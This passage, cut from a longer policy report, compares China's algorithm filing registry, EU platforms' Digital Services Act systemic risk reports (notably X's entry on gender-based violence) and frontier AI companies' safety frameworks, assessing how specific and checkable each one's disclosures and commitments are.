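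Nobody outside the government knows what share of the services required to file have done so, because there is no independent count of those services. But companies have practical reasons to file. Some app stores now refuse new apps that lack a filing number. Several local governments also pay companies for successful filings, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each algorithm, as Pi and colleagues report. That is ten times the maximum fine for failing to file.

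Subsidies for filing probably make the registry more complete, but its growth becomes harder to interpret. A company might file a minor algorithm, or submit two filings where one would do, to collect the money. No one has measured how often this happens. The payment depends on a successful filing, so it rewards companies for satisfying the reviewer but gives them no extra reason to be candid about risks.

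China also counts generative AI services under a separate filing procedure for large models. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed that filing, and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered, according to the CAC's notice on generative AI filings for September and October 2026. The same product can appear in both this register and the ordinary algorithm filings, so adding the totals would count some products twice.

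The filings do fairly well on all three tests as a census. An entry names a company and a product, anyone can check that the product exists, and officials know whom to call when something goes wrong. Sheehan and Du write that before the registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know" about algorithms. But Pi and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the registry is effective, so their data show what officials could learn from it, not what officials have done with it.

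### The filings as an account of risk

Officials depend largely on the self-assessment reports to learn which services are dangerous. Sheehan and Du wrote in 2022 that these reports could be "anything from cursory to comprehensive". Researchers still can't read them and have to judge them indirectly, from the templates, how officials review them and who writes them.

Researchers disagree about the templates. Pi and colleagues think that using a separate template for each type of algorithm shows a "sophisticated understanding" of how the technologies differ. Liu (2025), in *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service Regarding Filing Obligations*, calls the required content superficial and generic, and objects that it isn't adjusted to the level of risk. Both can be right, because the templates vary by type of algorithm and not by how much harm a system could do. A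 feed with a few thousand users and one with hundreds of millions would be reported under the same headings. But Liu bases the argument on the rules and the forms, and a company can write a detailed report on a generic template.

Liu also argues that officials review ordinary filings only for form. Pi and colleagues call this review a "procedural check", in contrast to the testing of large models, although they describe the system as a whole as "pre-market approval". Chinese legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a filing is a licence, an official confirmation, a notification or a record. Liu favours the last view, which fits the 2022 rules best because a service is already running when the company files. On this reading, a filing number shows that the paperwork was in order, and users shouldn't assume that officials found the algorithm safe.

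If officials check only that the documents are complete, a company gains little by reporting a problem they would otherwise miss. The report may still be useful after an accident or a wave of complaints, when investigators can compare what the company wrote with what its system did and cancel the filing if the company hid relevant facts. But this helps officials assign blame after the harm has happened.

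Some companies hire agencies to write their reports. According to an advertorial on Caixun for the filing agency Senchen Zhisuan (2026), the agency has served more than 200 clients and 98% of their filings pass, though the pass rate is a marketing claim. Its staff interview the client's employees, then draft the self-assessment report and the internal rules for managing the risks. An outside specialist may describe a system more clearly than its engineers would. But when an agency writes both documents, the client can complete the filing without doing much of the thinking it is supposed to prompt. We don't know how many companies work this way.

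Even a candid report helps only if officials can understand it. Sheehan and Du cite an account of a meeting with the CAC at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple language to explain their technology. This is one anecdote from 2022 or earlier, and the CAC has gained experience since then, partly from testing large models. Its workload has also grown. The register gained about 165 entries a month between January 2023 and November 2025, each with its own self-assessment. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, but could not observe how officials check them.

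Sheehan and Du are more hopeful about the system. They argue that even a sketchy register shows officials what information they lack and gives them grounds to demand more. They compare it to China's early internet controls, which were clumsy but became effective over time. The authorities have kept building on the system, first by adding generative AI and then, in 2025, by tying the labelling of AI-generated content to the existing procedures. These additions show that officials find the system convenient for imposing new duties. They are weaker evidence that officials learned about particular risks from the self-assessments, because news coverage and the rise of ChatGPT could have prompted the same rules.

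## What platforms write in their EU systemic risk reports

Anyone can download the risk reports that very large platforms publish under the DSA, whereas outsiders can't read a Chinese company's self-assessment report. In the first batch of DSA reports, Snapchat's ran to more than 200 pages and LinkedIn's to fewer than 40 (Albert 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*). The reports describe safeguards at length but give readers few figures for judging how well those safeguards work.

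### How a platform scores its risks

A platform starts by listing its risks. The DSA names broad categories of harm, and each company divides them up in its own way. In 2025, Meta sorted the risks of Facebook and Instagram into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, while TikTok used four categories (Chapman and Steinberg, *Measuring Risk*, 2026).

The company then scores each risk twice. The inherent risk is the danger if the platform did nothing about it, and the residual risk is the danger that remains after the company accounts for its safeguards, or "controls". In an earlier report, Meta scored 122 risks both ways, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*.

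X (2025), the social network formerly called Twitter, explains its method in its report for the year to June 2025. It estimates how probable a harm is and how severe. Severity has three parts: scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable groups), scale (how many EU users the material reaches) and remediability (whether anyone can undo the damage). Probability and severity together give the inherent risk. X then rates the strength of its controls and multiplies the two scores:

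residual risk = inherent risk × control strength

X puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2 and lower ones in Tier 3. It uses the tiers to decide what to work on next.

A company that overrates its safeguards will report too low a residual risk, even if it describes the inherent risk honestly. Suppose an inherent risk scores 12 and the company believes its controls remove half of it, so it reports a residual risk of 6. If the controls remove only a quarter, the residual risk is actually 9.

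### One entry: gender-based violence on X

X's 2025 report contains 13 assessments. The one on gender-based violence covers sexual harassment, gendered hate speech and non-consensual nudity, meaning intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them.

| Step | X's rating | Evidence X gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely | Number of enforcement actions, blacked out | How common the abuse is, including what X failed to find |
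| Scope | Very high | A description of the physical, psychological and financial harm | Little |
| Scale | Low to moderate | Number of user reports, blacked out | How many people saw the material |
| Remediability | From "possibly" to "not" remediable | A short argument | Little |
| Inherent risk | High | The ratings above | How X combined them |
| Control strength | Defined | A list of policies, training and tools | How much abuse the controls stop, and how fast |
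| Residual risk | Medium, Tier 2 | The ratings above | The scores behind the labels |

X rates the probability of a risk by counting the posts and accounts it acted against. That count rises when abuse gets worse, but also when moderators look harder for it.

The evidence of how far the abuse spreads is weaker still. X infers it from the number of user reports, which it concedes is "not a perfect measure". It is an especially poor measure of this harm, because people who look for stolen intimate pictures have no reason to report them and the victim may not know that they are online. X also gives some reports from June 2024 to July 2025 as a percentage of the total for July 2023 to June 2024. It may have copied the older dates from the previous year's text by mistake, but as printed, the percentage would mean little even to an official who could see it.

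The controls X lists include its rules, moderator training, block and mute buttons, and a new link to StopNCII.org. This service creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so participating platforms can recognise the image if someone uploads it. X doesn't say how many uploads the service has caught.

In the most useful sentence of the entry, X admits that "there is no proactive enforcement for NCN", its abbreviation for non-consensual nudity. X gives this as the reason for rating its controls "defined" and not "managed". The admission is specific enough for an official to ask why X waits for complaints, but it seems to conflict with X's description of the fingerprint tool, which checks images as people upload them. X's published plans for this area don't promise to add proactive enforcement. The two measures in them concern public health, mainly suicide and self-harm, although X makes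 a general promise elsewhere to detect more violations before users report them.

The ratings are also hard to reproduce. X gives elections and public health the same medium inherent risk and "defined" controls, but rates the residual risk as medium for elections and low for public health. Both results could be correct, since X multiplies scores and two risks labelled "medium" can have different scores. But the entries contain only the labels, so readers can't check the results.

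X reported that generative AI was making this kind of abuse easier, citing "a few incidents", but it kept the inherent risk at its 2024 level. The entry doesn't name Grok, X's AI chatbot.

The Commission sees the blacked-out figures, but they are only counts of what users reported and X acted on. They don't show how much abuse there was or what share of it X stopped.

### Late and partly blacked out

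X dated this report August 2025, and it became public late that year, when the earliest events it covers were more than a year old. When the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok, the newest public account of X's risks described the service as it was in June 2025.

The first round was slower. Most of the 19 services that published reports in late 2024 released assessments that had ended in August 2023. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only their newer assessments, while Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both. According to Albert, a Commission official later clarified that companies should publish their most recent assessment.

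Annual reports are a poor way to learn about a new feature, so the DSA also requires an assessment before a risky launch. In the Grok case, officials are examining whether X completed and submitted such an assessment before deployment, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. When Albert wrote, it was unclear whether companies would publish these assessments separately or include them in the annual ones.

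TikTok and X visibly blacked out parts of their first reports, while most other companies appeared to publish theirs in full. Albert offers a generous explanation, that the companies wanted to look open, and a cynical one, that the reports held hardly anything worth hiding. Either would account for the lack of visible redactions. X has continued to redact its reports, and Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, describes its redaction of moderation figures as extensive. He adds that no platform seems fully open about its data and calculations.

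### Long lists of safeguards, few results

Several organisations that have read the reports closely repeatedly complain that platforms write much more about harmful users and posts than about their own design, and list safeguards without showing that these work.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) criticizes parts of Snap's and YouTube's first-round reports. Snap, which runs Snapchat, spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being but mostly discussed harmful content. It didn't consider whether disappearing messages, or a feature that suggests adults to minors as contacts, might add to the risk. YouTube did better by openly considering whether its design could foster addiction in children, but it cited its time-management tools without saying whether they reduce that risk. The institute still thought the reports were a step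 forward, since companies had never before had to discuss such risks in public.

Readers usually can't tell whether a company left out a result or never measured it, but for some of these tools they can find out from documents in American lawsuits. Chapman and Steinberg, who also work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compared Meta's and TikTok's 2025 risk reports with internal papers and expert reports from cases about harm to minors. Both companies had measured how many young people used their safety tools, and for features such as break reminders and parental controls the share was often below 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's managers had at first required that new screen-time tools cut usage by no more than 5%. The risk reports present such tools as mitigations but omit such figures.

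This is the best evidence that the reports omit bad news the companies already have. But plaintiffs' lawyers chose many of the documents to win a case, and the figures largely describe American teenagers. We also don't know whether the Commission has received European figures. Still, a platform that tracks a tool's use this closely in one market can presumably do so in another.

When companies do publish a success rate, it can be less informative than it looks. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticizes X's accuracy figure for a label that limits how many people see a post. Users appealed against about 2% of the labels and won about 1% of those appeals, which X reads as roughly 99% accuracy. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that is 200 appeals and 2 reversals. The 99% covers only the 200 posts whose labels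 were appealed. Nobody rechecked the other 9,800, and the figure leaves out posts that should have been labelled but weren't.

ECNL also found that YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about in the first half of 2025, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the content in its complaints and reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL faults both companies for not discussing these numbers in their risk reports. The criticism is fair, although TikTok's two figures are compatible. If a platform removes 100 million posts and gets 2% wrong, it makes 2 million mistakes. Users could then successfully challenge 1.3 million of those removals, which would be 43% of about 3 million complaints. Readers need the error rate in a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave a post up.

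*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compares what eight platforms wrote about elections in their risk reports with their moderation records. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most extra measures for the European Parliament vote of June 2024, and TikTok described new automated ones. The eight platforms logged 1.58 billion moderation actions in the Commission's public database between March and October that year, but the pattern of enforcement didn't change significantly around the vote.

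The platforms may still have taken the election measures they reported. Some measures, such as prompts that send users to official voting information, involve no moderation and would never appear in the database. Tessa and colleagues also acknowledge that the database's structure may hide real changes. But two self-reported sources that should overlap did not corroborate each other, and an official could reasonably ask a platform to explain why.

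Platforms write even less about payments to creators than about design. Many share revenue with the people who post, which can reward whatever draws a large audience. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) rated seven platforms' latest reports on five criteria, including whether each company had considered that payments might encourage harmful posts or fund harmful people. LinkedIn scored 1 out of 20, and X scored highest with 7. What To Fix campaigns on this one subject, and Article 34's list of factors includes advertising but doesn't name payments to creators, so a company could argue that it didn't have to discuss them separately. That argument would be weaker for the platforms that launched new payment features during the year.

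### What changed from year to year

ECNL read three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with a focus on fundamental rights. It found five gaps:

- Companies didn't explain how they had identified and scored each risk.
- They treated fundamental rights less carefully than other risks, and barely examined how their own safeguards might harm those rights.
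- They gave too little data to support their claims.
- They named the outside groups they had consulted without showing what difference the advice made.
- They paid little attention to differences between EU countries and languages. X had no moderators at all for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

The later reports were easier to read. For example, all the platforms except YouTube had added a section on fundamental rights. But ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without saying which rights were most at stake.

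*From First to Second Iteration* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how the reports cover elections and civic debate. It compares the reports published in late 2024 with those of late 2025 and rates the newer ones from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) on four benchmarks: whether a company examines its own design, how broadly it understands civic debate, whether outsiders can assess its safeguards, and how open it is about its staff and consultations. No company scored above 3 on any benchmark. Meta scored 1 on whether outsiders can assess its safeguards, and Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X each scored 2. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the law requires an assessment specific to each service.

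Changes in wording are easier to spot than changes in risk. Bernard compared the 2025 reports with the previous year's and found that Google had replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information". Meta no longer mentioned its civil rights team, which it had disbanded. YouTube didn't mention that it had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy. When a passage disappears, a reader can't tell whether the company ended the measure, wanted to draw less attention to it or was saving space. Companies also keep changing their categories and scoring methods, so a lower risk score may be due to a new method rather than a safer service.

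Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech in early 2025. In its report that year, the company wrote that it had assessed the risks first and adopted "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations", using adjectives taken from Article 35. The claim should have been useful to a regulator, who would want to know what the assessment predicted and what happened afterwards.

Most of these critics are advocacy groups with an interest in stricter enforcement, and they read the public versions of the reports. They also cite and work with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. However, anyone can check their main factual claim, that the reports seldom give results for safeguards, by reading a few reports, though their ratings are more open to dispute. More favourably, the think tank CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management under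 the DSA* found some evidence in the first reports of companies working with others against illegal content.

The platforms' best defence is that nobody told them what to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concedes that the Commission had issued no formal guidance on metrics and that companies are badly placed to devise comparable ones on their own. The European Board for Digital Services' first yearly summary didn't supply metrics either. Watolla (2026) argues in *A critical examination of the European Board's first report* that the summary was largely a descriptive compilation. X adds in its own report that it may be impossible to reduce many risks to a negligible level without restricting users' rights.

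TikTok has answered officials more bluntly than the advocacy groups. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and that its risk assessment had disregarded signs of harm. A TikTok spokesperson called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform, according to Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission made a similar preliminary finding in November about TikTok's assessment of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps serving one kind of distressing video.

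### The 2026 reports

Companies were still publishing their 2026 reports at the start of December. For *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the reports already available, using an AI tool that can miss passages worded differently from the search terms.

The clearest change concerns children. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, too late for most companies to use in that year's reports. LinkedIn said at the time that the guidelines came out just as it was writing its report. In their 2026 reports, most companies compare their own practices with the guidelines. Snapchat has also added the risks of children under 13 getting onto the service and of criminals recruiting minors.

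This suggests that a concrete benchmark changes what companies write. Public worry about children online was growing anyway and probably explains some of the new attention, but it wouldn't have led so many companies to measure themselves against the same document. When a company disagrees with the benchmark, readers can at least see what officials asked for, what the company declined to do and why. Pornhub, for example, again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor rejected the argument.

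A company can mention a guideline without revealing anything. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines' provisions, but a reader would have to go through the guidelines one by one to find out what that means.

There is no comparable measure for AI-generated content. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok, this figure doesn't show what share was labelled. TikTok would have labelled 95% of them if there were 80 million, but only 15% if there were 500 million.

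Comparing the figure with older ones doesn't help much. In September 2025 TikTok (2025) counted 8.7 million AI videos that creators had labelled and about 5.5 million that it had labelled automatically. The newer total is more than five times as high, and the automatic share has risen from about 39% to 70%. TikTok may have become better at detection, people may have posted far more AI videos, or the two counts may cover different periods or regions.

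TikTok could estimate what share of its AI-generated videos are labelled by having people check a random sample of its videos. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, used this method in *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) to estimate how much of what people see on platforms is misleading. It drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers judged each one. If 10% of 500 randomly chosen posts are misleading, the true share is probably between about 7% and 13%. Random samples are harder for outsiders to get. Science Feedback asked platforms for them under the DSA's data access rules, and only LinkedIn supplied one.

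In its 2026 entry on gender-based violence, X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that X treats such images mostly as something people make with other tools and then post on the platform. The Commission, however, is investigating images that Grok itself produced. X's 2025 entry, written before that investigation began, described the danger in much the same way. If an entry concentrates on images from elsewhere, officials can't learn much from it about what Grok will generate on request or how often its safeguards fail.

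## What frontier safety frameworks commit companies to

A frontier safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises about future models, whereas a platform's risk report describes the past year. The company promises to take certain precautions before releasing a model if the model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. A regulator can hold the company to such a promise only if the text makes clear which ability and which precautions it covers, and few published frameworks do this well.

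### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have the same basic parts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, shows how these parts work together.

A company first lists the risks it will track. OpenAI lists four: large cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

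The company then sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses three tiers for every risk except manipulation, for which it has none yet. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can help a person with basic technical training make a known threat. It reaches Tier 3 when it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human.

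The company then tests the model. It can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it tests something related, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't include them. A low score helps rule out the dangerous ability. Because a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as the views of human experts, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment".

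A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, such as filters on its answers, monitoring of its users and tighter security around its weights. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards, and if the remaining risk is still above an "acceptable" level, it won't deploy the model until it has added more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older and voluntary policy, also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, the higher of its two thresholds.

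At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule the leaders. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the leaders can also decide without the group.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. So a threshold that contains no numbers can still lead a company to act. But OpenAI ran the tests and weighed the results itself. If it had reached the opposite conclusion, the wording of the threshold would have given outsiders little basis for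 disputing it.

### One threshold outsiders can check and one they can't

The Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. AI reaches it by producing a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeping up that pace for several months. If a step of that size took ten months in 2024, completing one in two months would match that pace.

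An outsider could check this roughly, because companies announce release dates and other people test the models. OpenAI could still keep a model to itself for months, and people could disagree about which improvements are generational, but they would at least be arguing about evidence. OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though it still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

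Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a model belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons under the company's Frontier Governance Framework. A Tier 1 model may give "minimal advantage" over public information, while a Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

Suppose researchers ran a safe version of the ideal experiment, giving 100 novices the tools available in 2021 and another 100 the model, and 5 people in the first group completed the task against 10 in the second. The model would have doubled the success rate, but 90 of the 100 people who used it would still have failed. OpenAI doesn't define "minimal" or "meaningful", so even an official with full access to the model and perfect data couldn't tell which word described the increase, or whether the model had crossed the threshold.

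### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, measured how common such vagueness is. They scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and model reports, but the new study covers only the frameworks because these contain a company's lasting commitments.

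The 65 criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted areas:

- identifying risks
- analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds
- treating risks with safeguards
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The study publishes the score for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, with the quotations and reasoning behind it, so readers can see why a company lost marks.

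| Company | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
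| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| *Best of all combined* | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row gives the score for a hypothetical company that copied the best existing text on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and averaged these as usual. The result is 54%, three times the median.

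### Where the promises are weakest

Hardly any company commits to looking for risks that its framework doesn't already list. Nine of the twelve score 0% on this, and the other three score at most 10%. This matters because the frameworks cover models with abilities that nobody has seen before.

Companies also rarely state how much risk they will accept, and all twelve score below 25% on this criterion. A complete statement would combine a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance each year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. A company could publish that definition whether it would accept a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of such harm each year.

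The safeguards have the same problem. A framework could require, for example, that safeguards block more than 99% of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help. No company scores above 10% for setting numerical targets of this kind.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, score 0% on internal audit, in which someone inside the company independently checks that it follows its own rules. More companies mention outside auditors. Anthropic planned a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether the safeguards worked.

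Many of the most important promises contain the word "may". In xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is serious enough. Other companies' promises depend on what competitors' models can do. Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could be free to continue if a rival released an equally dangerous model first. An official would need to know what every competitor's model can do before concluding that Meta had broken its promise.

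If a company writes that it "may" do something, it is consistent with that statement whether or not it acts, so California's Attorney General can never base a case on it.

The frameworks look much better when judged only by the topics they cover. METR, a research group that tests AI models, checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for nine standard elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found accountability measures in all twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Stelling and colleagues, however, gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, and gave eight of them 25% or less. The frameworks include the expected topics, but they often contain few commitments that an outsider could hold the companies to.

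Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account. Loose wording and frequent revision may be sensible while a company is still learning to manage a new kind of risk, but they are a bigger problem in California, where the law uses the company's own framework as the standard to enforce.

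### What the scores leave out

The study scores companies' written commitments, which may differ from their conduct. A company may take more care than it states publicly, or it may break a clear promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model report its framework had led readers to expect. The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is wise, so a company can earn high marks for a precise threshold that is set far too high.

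The standard is demanding. Airlines and nuclear plants had decades to develop their methods, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. SaferAI's own people helped devise the standard, and three of the study's six authors also worked on the paper its criteria come from. SaferAI also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

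Small differences in the ranking mean little. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also covered conduct and research. The main findings don't depend on the exact scores, because anyone can check the frameworks for a stated probability or an internal auditor.

Some of the texts have also changed since the study scored them. The 34% is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which no longer applies. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

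For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai received a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute urges these last four companies to publish a full framework, which Mistral and Z.ai had promised at Seoul.

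The B- and the 34% are not directly comparable, because the experts set their own weights and could judge a company by what they thought reasonable today. The experts agree with Stelling and colleagues on the main weaknesses, finding that the newer frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The index groups its questions under the same four headings as SaferAI's study, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

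### Whether the law made the texts more specific

SB 53 took effect between two editions of that index. The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), listed measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards among the basics that companies still lacked. Seven months later, the experts again asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable or numerical thresholds. But they noted that these companies and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

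Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a document for SB 53, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). This new Frontier Compliance Framework covers the legal duties, while the existing Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy rather than the framework because it was more comprehensive.

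OpenAI now has two documents as well. It calls the Frontier Governance Framework its framework under SB 53 and says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A promise that appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework isn't part of the framework that SB 53 enforces, although a materially false statement there could still bring a penalty.

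Comparing OpenAI's two texts shows what the legal duty changed. Both use almost the same wording for the threshold on helping novices with biological and chemical weapons. The legal text omits the one-fifth threshold for AI research, which outsiders could roughly check. Its top tier for loss of control instead describes a model that is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" the views of outside experts.

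Other parts became more exact. The legal text sets the threshold for severe risk at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the voluntary policy. OpenAI commits to publishing and explaining material changes to the framework within 30 days. It will review the framework every 12 months and consider every six months whether to update the model reports on its most capable models. It also names the two group companies responsible for compliance, one in the United States and one in Ireland.

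Most of these details come directly from SB 53 or the EU Code. OpenAI's text is precise where the rules are, but mostly as vague as before where the rules leave the choice to the company. Platforms responded similarly to the Commission's guidelines on protecting children.

The EU Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring precise thresholds, because risk tiers under the Code must be "measurable". OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers measurable, but the published descriptions contain no measurements. Tier 3, for example, refers to finding serious flaws in "many" well-protected systems. The published text summarizes the framework that OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the AI Office, unlike California's officials, may have the missing figures.

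This comparison covers one company that already had a detailed policy, and the law may have done more for companies that didn't. Anthropic's own case for SB 53 is that it turns practices responsible developers already follow into duties, so that nobody can quietly drop them when competition gets tougher. That is a benefit, but it preserves existing promises without making them clearer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* calls what the act requires "disclosure of intentions", rather than proof that a company can do what it describes.

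### The case for leaving room for judgment

Developers have good reasons not to commit to exact rules. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft defends thresholds described in words because they offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these models. If a company fixes a test score in advance, a harmless model may exceed it or a dangerous one may not. The company must then follow a bad rule or break its own framework, which SB 53 punishes. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having no tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring a released model will reveal influence campaigns better than any test before release.

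Secrecy is sometimes necessary too. A published list of safeguards can help the people trying to defeat them, and OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. The threats also change quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for agreeing on safeguards now and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". Anthropic likewise wants legal standards that can adapt as better practices emerge.

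These reasons don't explain all the vagueness. If they did, companies would be vague about the same things, but the 54% figure shows that on many points at least one company writes much more clearly than the rest.

This undermines the developers' case more on governance than on risk analysis. On risk analysis, the best texts combined reach only 39%. No company has published a convincing way to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe, and it would be unfair to blame them all for lacking a method that may not exist. On governance, the best texts combined reach 75%, while the median is 20%. Companies can improve their governance without new science, for example by appointing a risk officer, as Anthropic has done, or promising a yearly outside audit, as G42 has.

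Security is a weaker excuse than it sounds for being vague about many safeguards. Amazon spends nearly three pages on how it protects its models from theft and names the encryption standards it uses. This detail earned it the highest score in that area, 74%. SB 53 also lets companies redact details that would help an attacker. Changing threats are a reason to revise a promise often, which the law allows if the company explains the change, but they are not a reason to write "may" about what the company will do today.

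The 54% probably overstates what a company could achieve. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, which favours scores where the scorers happened to be generous. Sixteen of the 65 best scores also belong to companies outside the leading five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise to stop at a threshold it doesn't expect to reach. No company has tried to keep all these promises at once.

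Even if the figure were much lower, most companies would still have plenty to copy, especially on governance. The state of the science is a good reason for a loosely worded threshold on biological weapons, but it doesn't explain why seven of the twelve companies said nothing about internal audit.

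## How safety frameworks change and what companies say about the changes

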